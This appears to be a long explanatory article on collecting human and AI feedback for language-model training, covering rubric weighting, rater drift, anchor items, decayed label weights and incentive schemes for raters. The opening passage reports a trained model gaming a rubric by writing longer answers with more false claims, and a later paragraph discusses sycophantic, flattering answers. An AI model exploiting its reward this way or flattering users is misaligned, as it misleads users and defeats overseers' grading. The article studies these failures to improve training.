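The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that the content was true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

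Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help. They also ran each set-up only once, and the panel was not human. Still, a general preference for length among the judges can't explain the result, because the panel preferred the shorter answers without the rubric.

Developers have several ways to limit this kind of exploitation:

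- They can make the judge quote the text that meets each criterion, as *OPD Before RL* does when it regrades answers.
- They can leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), so that the policy never trains on quite the same rubric twice.
- They can look for faults in the rubric and repair them before training starts, which is the aim of *RubricArmor* (2026).
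- They can regularly grade the policy's answers with a second, stronger judge and watch whether the two judges' scores move apart. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a judge with a fixed bias gives scores that are always too high or too low by the same amount, so a fixed bias cannot make one curve rise while the other falls.

The last check would have caught GPT-4o-mini's false credits, but it can miss a gap in the rubric if the second judge uses the same criteria. Someone also has to compare the answers without the rubric.

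### Collecting both kinds of rating

Pairwise choices show only which output is better, while criterion scores can also show where to look for the reason. In JudgmentBench, GPT-5.4 often put the quality levels in the wrong order when it scored legal outputs with rubrics. Excellent outputs earned more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more in deductions (3.0 against 1.9), which left them slightly behind. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent work scored above intermediate work rose from 37% to 83%. The longer outputs may have given the grader more to object to, or they may really have contained more mistakes. A lawyer could find out which by checking the deductions, and people auditing a system later could use the same record.

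With both kinds of rating, developers can also work out how much each criterion matters to people. If an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its criterion scores, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_k \beta_k (s_{A,k} - s_{B,k})\right)$$

where $\beta_k$ is the weight that best explains people's choices. Suppose that adding an instruction to rinse, with everything else equal, makes people prefer a kettle answer 75% of the time, and that a friendlier tone does so 60% of the time. The weights are then ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so rinsing should count about 2.7 times as much as friendliness. Mittal and colleagues used the same kind of model to compare developers with AI judges, although a model supplied their criterion scores.

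Choices that the criterion scores don't predict are also useful. If two answers get identical scores on every criterion but 80% of people prefer one of them, the rubric is probably missing something. Developers can read such pairs, add a criterion and test whether it predicts new choices.

The two kinds of rating should come from different people where possible. Someone who has just picked a favourite may give it high marks on every criterion, and someone who has just worked through a checklist may pay less attention to anything not on it. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups for error reports and overall scores, and in JudgmentBench no lawyer used both methods on the same task. JudgmentBench's lawyers took about two and a half times as long to complete a rubric as to make a choice, so a developer could save money by collecting choices on every pair and criterion scores on only a sample.

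Models can also turn people's choices into criteria. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes criteria to explain each choice a person made between two images. A separate step discards criteria that do not reproduce the person's choice, and the model combines the rest into one rubric. AI judges that used these rubrics agreed with human preferences 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often than the same judges without them. Lv and colleagues used human preferences between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics.

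Huang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They used rubric scores to propose a preference for each of 1,331 pairs of legal answers, then kept only the pairs where a person agreed. When people rechecked 5% of the pairs without seeing the earlier decisions, they agreed with the stored preference about 80% of the time, so a rubric and one human check do not settle every case.

Criteria derived from raters' choices can reproduce the faults in those choices. If the lawyers in JudgmentBench preferred some documents mainly for their length, a model asked to explain their choices might write a criterion such as "covers the issues thoroughly". That would look like a sensible legal standard, but training on it would produce longer documents. Developers could check for this by testing the criterion on pairs in which the shorter document is better.

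## Do raters' standards change over time?

Raters can become stricter or more lenient while their rubric stays the same, and they can start to care about qualities that they used to ignore. Both changes count as rater drift, which has at least four causes:

- Raters compare a system with what it did recently, so they expect more as it improves.
- Raters work out what they want by looking at examples.
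- Raters get tired or distressed.
- Developers change the instructions.

Any of these could lower the average score by the same amount, but they call for different responses. A tired rater needs a break, while one who has just noticed a new kind of mistake may need to go back and correct some earlier ratings.

### Comparison with recent behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues tested the effect of recent behaviour on ratings by having people train a virtual dog online. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe path. After every step, the person rated the dog on a slider from -50 to 50.

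The dog made three trips, all programmed in advance. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third it always took the detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of that third trip.

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. The means in the first two rows differ by 28 points, which is more than one standard deviation. Fatigue can't explain this because everyone had rated the same number of trips. The "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment shows that people reward improvement, but it doesn't show that they punish decline more than a lack of progress. It also compared different people, and the researchers had told them what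 to expect. Still, someone who trains an improving system sees bad, alright and good behaviour in turn, so their standard would probably rise in the same way.

This is why COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues designed (and which also corrects for reaction time), treats a rating as an advantage instead of a fixed reward:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward expected if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its current policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the total expected if it follows that policy from $s$ onward. Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe path 10. For a dog that always walks through the green squares, the detour's advantage, $Q^\pi - V^\pi$, is 6. For a dog that always takes the detour, it is 0, and for one that always takes the shortest safe path, it is -4.

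TAMER learns to predict a single rating for each action in each situation, so it would have to fit one value to these three ratings. COACH uses each rating to adjust the dog's current policy. The rating of 6 makes the detour more likely while it is still an improvement, and the rating of -4 makes it less likely once the dog knows a better route.

COACH also tolerates a rater who becomes stricter about everything. If the rater subtracts the same amount $c$ from every action in a situation, the average effect on the policy update is proportional to

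$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The result is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. The rater's new strictness adds noise but doesn't push the policy in any direction. This holds only if training uses the ratings while the policy is still roughly the same as when the rater gave them. A stored rating of 6 from the dog's worst days would teach a well-trained dog to take the detour again.

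MacGlashan and colleagues designed a case in which TAMER fails because of this. They used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. The robot then moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier rapid ones combined and so lowered TAMER's predicted rating for staying still below its predicted rating for moving. With COACH, any positive rating makes the rated action more likely.

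However, the dog ratings do not fit the advantage formula exactly. The detour has an advantage of 0 for a dog that always takes it, yet people rated that dog -18.3. They may have been comparing the detour with the shortest path, which they had seen in the examples. The formula also wrongly predicts that the good dog would get the lowest rating.

Pairwise choices avoid much of the problem that changing standards cause for scores and thumbs ratings, because a rater who expects more of both answers can still prefer the same one. Medical examiners have shown a similar contrast effect, scoring a trainee lower after a strong performance and higher after a weak one. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) describe three earlier experiments in which the effect was typically about 0.6 standard deviations, but they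 found no such effect in the exam they studied. One possible reason they give is that the exam's marking scheme specified each task in more detail. A clear rubric might therefore make raters rely less on the previous answer.

### Learning what to look for

A rater's idea of good work can also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine developers checking a language model's work on 100 tweets. In the standard task, the model had to list the entities, such as companies, in each tweet. The developers gave outputs a thumbs up or down and chose written criteria, which software turned into automatic checks.

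Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required the entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with even one exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they often discover those criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

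Suppose a rater starts by requiring that all entities in an output be proper nouns, then halfway through requires only that most are. If 30 of 100 outputs contain one entity that is not a proper noun, about 15 of them get a thumbs down and 15 similar ones get a thumbs up. Without time stamps, the rater would seem indecisive. Time stamps would let a developer see the change and ask the rater to go back over the first half.

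Test-retest consistency can be misleading here too. One developer twice gave an output a thumbs down just to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. This person would score higher on a consistency check than someone who had honestly changed their mind.

The experiment was small, and the developers may have changed "all" to "most" either because they realised their first rule was needlessly strict or because they lowered their standard to match what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same question after observing drift among experts and lay users. Some themes became less common once people saw outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. Language models that wrote criteria also tended to follow the outputs they were shown.

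In other studies, the changes look more like learning. Users in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) often made their criteria more specific, for instance by defining "inclusive" for a task about emails. In *iRULER* (2026), people found logical flaws in their own rubrics when they applied them to real writing. One participant in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. The age criterion would be useful for any set of patients, not only the cases that prompted it.

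A fairer test of the two explanations would be to show two groups different samples of outputs and compare their final criteria. Similar criteria would suggest that people had discovered what they wanted, while different criteria would suggest that the samples had shaped their views. Developers can reduce the problem by having raters first settle their criteria on a practice batch. One of the nine developers suggested using at least 20 examples. But the criteria may have to change again if a new version of the model makes new kinds of mistakes.

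### Tired and distressed raters

People who train robots and other agents tend to give less feedback as training goes on. They may be satisfied with what the agent has learned or they may be tired, and a count of button presses doesn't show which.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to study how a rater's emotional state and attention affect their choices. Pay and workload could influence both, but the paper focuses mainly on distressing material. They hypothesize that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over those that move on to practical help.

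The paper presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but it does not measure this effect. Most of its evidence of distress comes from content moderators, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do show why a small shift could matter. If $p_0$ is the normal probability of preferring the sympathetic answer, $f$ is the share of labels from affected raters and $\delta$ is the change in their preference, the average preference becomes

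$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With illustrative values of 0.5 for $p_0$, 0.2 for $f$ and 0.15 for $\delta$, the average rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these labels gives the sympathetic answer an extra reward of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Policy training can then amplify this difference. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the sympathetic answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the original model. If $\lambda$ were, say, 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

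Adding raters would not remove the three-point shift. Agreement checks could also miss it, because raters who have all shifted in the same direction still agree. Shared working conditions would make the shift harder to measure too. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within each group is 0.1, their ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people.

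The most direct of the five predictions is that the longer raters work with distressing material, the more they prefer validating answers. To test this, researchers would need records of who rated what, when, and what else each rater had recently read, which companies usually keep internal. They would also have to account for changes in the prompts, the model and the rubric.

The planned pilot study needs only public models. It would give 200 prompts to three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B and check whether software can reliably measure validation and sympathy in the answers. Even a positive result would provide little evidence about human fatigue, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the second stage. A controlled experiment would be more informative. Raters could judge the same pairs before and after a shift in which one group sees distressing material and the other sees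 neutral material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest similar experiments, with ethical review because of the risk to participants.

### Changed instructions

The effects of new instructions are easier to trace because the instructions have a date. If a developer tells raters on 1 June to penalise unnecessary length, scores for long answers should drop at once and for most raters, whereas fatigue should develop more gradually. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend checking whether sudden changes in the labels coincide with new rubrics, model versions or vendor policies. But developers often change several things together. If a new model and a new rubric arrive on the same day, the developer can't tell from the dates alone which of them raised the average score.

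### Drift in exams and classrooms

The best measurements of drift come from education. Yeates and colleagues studied a practical exam for medical students in which examiners also scored videos of earlier performances, mixed in with the live ones. Some examiners saw a given video among their first eight performances and others saw it later. On a scale from 6 to 27, examiners gave the videos an average of 19.9 when they saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them later. The difference is about 0.35 standard deviations, and since the videos were identical, it must have come from the examiners.

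When Yeates and colleagues analysed all the scores from the exam together, they found no clear trend. Someone who looked only at the overall pattern would have missed the change. (It is also possible that examiners grew impatient with the videos in particular, and not with the students.)

Yeates and colleagues describe two earlier exam studies that found drift in opposite directions. Neither study used repeated performances, so neither could rule out a change in the students.

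| Setting | Apparent change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical videos in a medical exam | Stricter | 1.3 points, or 0.35 standard deviations |
| Practice exam with ten stations | More lenient | 8.8% from first station to last |
| Third-year undergraduate exam | Stricter | 3.27% from first group to last |
| US school tests, 2016 to 2018 | Mixed | Less than 1 point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points |

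The school figures come from Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, researchers at the testing company Measurement Incorporated, who compared raters' scores with those experts had given the same answers. Maths scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The effect on students' results was tiny, probably in part because changes in opposite directions offset each other. A reward model trained on a single overall score would get less protection from such offsetting if its raters all drifted the same way.

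Practice does not reliably make raters agree more with each other. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001), Hoskens and Wilson found that essay raters moved towards the group's average over five scoring periods, while their team leaders received feedback on the raters' strictness. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (2014), Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey studied observations of 458 teachers over two years and found that the observers' standards moved further apart. Those standards drifted most in the observers' first days and continued to drift for nearly two years, while the teaching itself changed little.

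Developers can't rely on raters to know whether they have become stricter. The doctors who marked a clinical exam in *"On the same page"?* could not judge their own strictness accurately. Their estimates became less accurate after they received feedback, and the feedback did not clearly reduce the differences between the doctors.

### Using anchor items to measure drift

An anchor item is an unchanged item that raters judge again at intervals. The exam videos worked this way, although different examiners saw them early and late. Suppose a developer collects ratings of a chatbot in March and June, and includes the same set of old answers both times:

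| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.6 |
| Anchor items | 3.3 | 3.7 | +0.4 |

The anchors did not improve, so their 0.4 increase comes from more lenient raters. Subtracting it from the total increase of 0.6 leaves 0.2 as the chatbot's real improvement.

Drift can also hide progress. If raters expect more as the chatbot gets better, the average for new answers might stay at 3.4 while the anchors fall from 3.3 to 2.9. The developer might conclude from the flat average that training had stopped working, even though the chatbot had improved by 0.4.

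The subtraction assumes that raters' standards have changed equally for old and new answers. That assumption would fail if raters recognised the anchors and repeated their earlier scores, or if the anchors were all short and raters had become more lenient only about long answers. Anchors should therefore cover the same range as the new answers, and nothing should mark them as old. Scoring the anchors separately on each criterion would show whether raters had become more lenient in general or only about, say, friendliness.

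Estimating drift precisely takes many anchors. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.8 across anchors, the 95% interval for the drift with 25 anchors is about 0.1 to 0.7, so the chatbot's improvement could be anywhere from -0.1 to 0.5. With 400 anchors, the improvement would be between about 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges exclude the uncertainty in the scores of the new answers, which would widen them.

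The choice of anchors can make raters' standards appear to change when they have not. If a developer picks only answers that scored 5 in March, some of those scores will have been high by chance, and the average will probably fall when the answers are rated again in June. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which a second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever the first score was. If 90 of 100 anchors first scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to about 1.5 and raters seem stricter. If 80 of the 100 first scored 1, the average rises from 1.2 to about 1.5 and the same raters seem more lenient.

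To solve this, Donoghue and Sgammato propose having a second person score some of the answers in March, when they are first rated. The developer can then take those that the first rater gave a 5 and compare the second person's March scores with the new scores from June. Luck in the first rater's scores affects both sets equally. Picking anchors at random from the whole range of answers also avoids the problem.

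### Giving old labels less weight

When preferences really have changed, developers can train mostly on recent labels. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO, a version of the DPO algorithm that multiplies each label's contribution to the error by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is the time of label $i$, $h_i$ measures how strongly the policy favours the answer the person preferred, and $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a label loses half its weight about every 14 time steps, and a label 50 steps older than the newest one has about 8% of the newest label's weight.

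The method needs a time stamp, $t_i$, for every label, which should record when the person made the judgement. If a vendor delivers six weeks of labels together and the database stores only the delivery date, they will all get the same weight.

Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on a Llama 2 model with artificial drift. In one test, they gradually changed the preferred answers to survey questions from those of Americans to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In other tests, the labels switched suddenly from one reward model's preferences to another's. The gap between the methods reached 20% when the switch was recent and affected most of the labels. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference to ordinary DPO's results.

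Giving old labels less weight also wastes information if raters' standards haven't changed. With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and equal numbers of labels at each step, 100 steps of weighted labels are about as informative as 39 steps of unweighted ones. In a test without drift, non-stationary DPO still matched ordinary DPO, so the remaining information must have been enough for that task. A developer with less data might get worse results from the weighting.

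The tests also made the latest labels correct by design. If raters tire over a six-week project, the last labels are the worst, and this method would give them the most weight. Choosing $\gamma$ is also difficult. In the tests that switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated it from the date of the switch, which a developer would know only if someone had recorded it.

### When is a changed standard an error?

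Suppose a rater used to approve answers about descaling a kettle with vinegar that didn't mention rinsing, but now rejects them. If the rater has learned that vinegar can leave a taste, the new ratings are better and the old ones need correcting. If the developer has just added rinsing to the rubric, both sets are right under the rubric that applied at the time. If the rater is tired and rejects every answer that takes effort to read, the new ratings are wrong.

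To tell whether fatigue or learning changed a rater's standard, a developer can have the rater judge the old answers again after a rest. A change due to fatigue should mostly disappear, while one due to learning should remain. The rater should not see their earlier ratings, because people often defend a choice they are told they made, even if they didn't make it, as the choice-blindness experiment showed. The developer can also check the new standard against facts, for example by descaling a few kettles and tasting the water.

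Even a lasting standard can be a poor guide for training. Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the most important, which is reasonable when the world or the user's needs have changed, but less so when the AI system itself has changed what users prefer. In the experiments on sycophancy, flattering answers made people more certain that they were right. Months of such answers might also make honest criticism seem rude, and training on the most recent ratings would then lead to more flattery. Comparing users' ratings with those of people who had not used the system would help show whether this had happened.

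When a rater has learned something since giving their old labels, reducing the weight of those labels only partly corrects them. A thumbs up for an answer about cleaning a kettle that leaves out rinsing still counts in that answer's favour, however little weight it has, so it is better to have someone rate the answer again.

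## What motivates raters to judge carefully?

Rating an old answer again helps only if the rater reads it carefully this time. Careful reading takes effort, and a label alone doesn't show whether the rater thought for two minutes or two seconds. Economists call this moral hazard, a problem that arises when one person pays another for work whose quality the payer can't observe directly.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater by a single number, $\eta$, which is the share of items the rater judges carefully. On the rest, the rater guesses. A developer could estimate $\eta$ by having an expert judge some of the same pairs and counting how often the two agree:

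$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ measures how clear the preferences are. It is 1 if everyone prefers the same answer in every pair, but only 0.16 if people always split 70 to 30. In the second case, the expert would agree with a fully careful rater on 58% of pairs. If the rater guessed on a fifth of the pairs, agreement would fall only to 56.4%. Detecting such a small difference takes a lot of checking. For three real preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. A developer with the budget to do that every week could have the experts do the rating instead.

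They propose repeating items instead, so that each rater is compared with their own earlier choices rather than an expert's. If careful raters match their earlier choices 95% of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of the items will match 86% of the time, a much easier difference to detect. But the 95% is an assumption, and the ten people who judged the same items again after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched only 68% of their earlier choices. If careful raters do no better than that, the careless one would match 64%, and the advantage over expert checks mostly disappears. Repeats also fail to catch raters who consistently follow a lazy rule, such as always picking the longer answer.

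### Three ways to pay

Suppose a rater receives 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Judging them all carefully takes effort that the rater values at $20, and clicking at random takes none. The table shows what each kind of rater has left after subtracting the value of that effort.

| Payment for 100 pairs | Careful rater | Rater who clicks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay of 30 cents per pair | $10.00 | $30.00 |
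| $5, plus $30 for getting at least 8 of 10 hidden questions right | $14.65 | $6.64 |
| $10, plus $1 for each agreement with a careful rater beyond what chance would produce | $13.00 | $10.00 |

With flat pay, the careless rater ends up $20 better off. Doubling the rate to 60 cents would raise both raters' pay but leave that gap at $20.

The second scheme mixes in hidden questions to which the developer knows the answers. A careful rater who gets each one right 95% of the time has a 99% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 5% for someone who clicks at random. The easiest way to cheat is to spot the hidden questions. A rater who recognised all ten, perhaps from an earlier batch, could read only those and end up with $32.65.

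A rater can also do just enough to pass. Someone who reads four pairs in five and guesses the rest ends up with $14.36, slightly less than the careful rater. Adding more hidden questions while keeping the same pass mark makes the problem worse. If everything is multiplied by ten, so that the batch has 1,000 pairs and 100 hidden questions, the careful rater ends up with $150 and the one who guesses a fifth of the pairs gets about $179. The larger test measures accuracy more precisely, so a rater whose accuracy is safely above the pass mark has little to gain from being more careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. As the number of hidden questions grows, raters reduce their effort towards the level needed to pass, so the developer has to keep adjusting the mark and the pay. Liu, Wang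 and colleagues find that pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal result faster than a single pass mark does.

The third scheme, peer prediction, needs no known answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the method to language models, gives the intuition that an honest and informed answer helps predict other people's answers. The developer can therefore pay raters according to how well their answers match or predict those of others. In the table, two careful raters agree on 73 pairs out of 100, as InstructGPT's raters did, and a rater who clicks at random agrees with a careful rater on 50.

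Paying raters $1 for every agreement would be a mistake, because raters who all clicked the first answer every time would earn $100 each for no work. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, prevent this by subtracting an estimate of how often raters would agree without judging the answers. In simplified form, the developer checks how often two raters' clicks match on different pairs of answers, where any match is a coincidence. Raters who always click the first answer match just as often on different pairs as on the same pair, so they get no bonus.

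Subtracting the agreement expected by chance does not stop raters from using a shared shortcut. If every rater picks the longer answer, and that answer appears first in half of the pairs, they agree on all 100 pairs but would match on only 50 by chance. Each rater then earns a $50 bonus for almost no effort, which is far more than the careful raters earn.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for subjective comparisons, including those used in RLHF. It combines a bonus with a penalty and assumes that if people usually prefer A to B, then A also beats any third answer at least as often as B does. Under that assumption, each rater does best by answering honestly when the others do, and raters can't earn more by all adopting some other strategy. This encourages raters to report their preferences honestly, but it cannot make them read closely before forming those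 preferences. It also relies on a rater's own preference being a good clue to other people's. Someone who prefers paragraphs but knows that most raters prefer bulleted lists would earn more by choosing the list.

### Known answers to questions of taste

Hidden questions work well when raters are spotting typos or identifying animals in photographs, but preferences rarely have a correct answer. If people split evenly between two responses, a careful rater fails the question as often as a careless one. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore recommend hidden questions that look like the rest of the batch but have near-certain answers. To find them, they pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. For the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident, the model agreed with the recorded preference over 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets they tested.

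They tried this with 90 paid online raters, who each picked the safer response in nine pairs. Two pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half of the raters, the tests were ordinary-looking pairs with clear answers. For the other half, the same pairs included an instruction such as "please select Response 2 to get the bonus". The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs.

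| Type of test | Raters who passed | Raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both tests identified better raters, but the ordinary-looking pairs separated them from the rest by 11 points instead of 7. With 45 people in each half and seven pairs per person, that difference could be luck. Two questions are also very few, since a rater who clicks at random passes both a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

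The results show that hidden questions can identify careful raters. Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers needed a way to measure accuracy, so it is unknown how the same raters would have handled a close choice.

Choosing test questions with a reward model can also cost raters money for disagreeing with the model when it is confidently wrong, for instance because it overrates long answers. The next reward model would then learn from raters selected partly for agreeing with the last one. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts review the candidate questions, which should catch the worst cases.

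### More work or better work?

Most of the experimental evidence on pay comes from older studies of online workers doing tasks with checkable answers. In a 2009 experiment by Mason and Watts, higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do each one better. Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), when they asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to find 20 typos in an article for 50 cents.

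Some workers could earn an extra $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that others had found. They found 1.3 more typos on average than workers without a bonus. Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally did equally well, which is unexpected given the flat-pay row in the earlier table. The reason seems to be that even flat pay on this site depends on the employer accepting the work. If the employer rejects it, the worker loses the payment and some of their reputation. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found at least one typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. So the higher flat pay probably worked because people had more to lose. Paying the extra $1 only for good work was still cheaper, at 97 cents per person instead of $1.50.

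In a second task, people looked for differences between pairs of images. A $1 bonus for good work improved their accuracy more than the same amount of unconditional pay did.

Raising the bonus helped only up to a point. A five-cent bonus made little or no difference to the proofreading. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base pay, and that there was no group without a bonus. Workers did work harder when the bonus rose between two similar tasks, and less hard when it fell. They may have treated the first payment as the normal rate. A developer who cuts pay halfway through a project could therefore get worse ratings than one who paid the lower rate from the start.

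Bonuses barely improved the quality of work on two other tasks, reading handwriting and transcribing heavily accented speech. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, so there was little room for improvement. Transcribers got only about 75% of the words right, but those who spent longer were no more accurate, so they had probably reached the limit of their ability. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate and checking whether people who take longer do better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help.

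That advice is useful for AI ratings because effort improves some judgements much more than others. A rater can check whether an answer about a kettle mentions rinsing by reading to the end, but a bonus won't help a rater without medical training recognise an unsafe dose. But the pilot needs a measure of quality, and *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* notes that the studies in which pay improved performance all had objective ways to check the work. For subjective ratings, a developer could plant a few known errors, though that would only measure how carefully raters look for errors of that kind.

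People also work for reasons other than money. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that the work would help cancer researchers, gave a second no reason, and told a third that its work would be discarded.

| | Helps cancer researchers | No reason given | Will be discarded |
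|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who finished at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Workers who finished at least five | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

The medical purpose clearly increased the amount of work people did but had no significant effect on accuracy. The message about discarding the work had no significant effect on how many images people labelled, but it lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points in an analysis of individual images. The true drop in accuracy may be larger, since the people who left were probably the least motivated.

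Those who finished the task under the "discarded" message did not rate it as significantly less meaningful than the group that got no reason did, so the message may not have demoralised them. A simpler explanation, which Chandler and Kapelner also give, is that people take less care over work that they expect nobody to check. If so, telling raters that someone will read and use their ratings could protect quality more than an inspiring description of the project would.

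### Insecure work, time limits and chatbots

The typo experiment suggests that some insecurity makes people work harder, because workers who might lose their payment found more mistakes than those whose payment was guaranteed. The result is less reassuring for subjective ratings, because a rater who fears losing work might choose whichever answer they think the checker prefers, whereas a proofreader can only look for more typos. Agreement would then rise, but the developer would learn less about what people think.

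Long sessions can also lower quality. In the cell-marking experiment, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower once people had labelled more than ten images. Fatigue is one possible reason, but the researchers suspected that people who labelled so many images were working too fast. Pay had also dropped from 10 cents for the first image to 2 cents by the ninth, or 24 cents an hour at the average speed of five minutes per image.

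Time limits can turn an hourly wage into flat pay per item. Suppose a company pays $15 an hour and allows two minutes per pair, but careful reading takes four. A careful rater either works half the time unpaid, which cuts the wage to $7.50 an hour, or stops reading halfway. A limit also affects some tasks much more than others. The lawyers in JudgmentBench typically needed about two minutes for a choice but nearly five for a rubric, so a three-minute limit would have hurt mainly the rubric scores. Training on hurried ratings can reward answers that only look right, because a rater without time to check an answer has to judge it by appearance.

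A rater under this kind of pressure can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. None of the checks described so far detects this reliably. Chatbots are likely to get hidden questions right, especially if a reward model chose the questions with the clearest answers. Two raters who use the same chatbot will usually agree, so peer prediction would pay them well, and asking the chatbot again will often produce the same choice. The developer would be paying human wages for a model's opinions, and might mistake the high agreement for good human judgement. Very short or unusually regular response times could reveal some of these raters. A developer could also ask a rater to explain a few choices in a live conversation, though that costs far more than a hidden question.

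Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the rating platform Outlier and was surprised by how many people had tried to cheat the system. One post can't show how common cheating is. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume instead that poor ratings often come from people who are exhausted or lack the right expertise. Bonuses and penalties are a poor remedy for either problem.

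### Which format takes less effort?

A developer can also make careful rating less work. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 20 people train simulated robots in two 30-minute sessions, held in random order. In one session they scored single clips as good or bad, and in the other they chose the better of two clips. People found choosing more demanding and felt more discouraged and insecure while doing it. They gave about 14 scores a minute, compared with 8.7 choices.

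Choosing is slower than scoring partly because each choice requires watching two clips. People watched more clips per minute while choosing (about 17) than while scoring (about 14). But a good-or-bad score can carry as much information as a choice, so scoring still produced more potential information per minute. The robots trained with scores performed about as well as those trained with choices, or better. Choosing was slowest when the two clips were very similar, and in one of the three tasks it took more than twice as long per rating.

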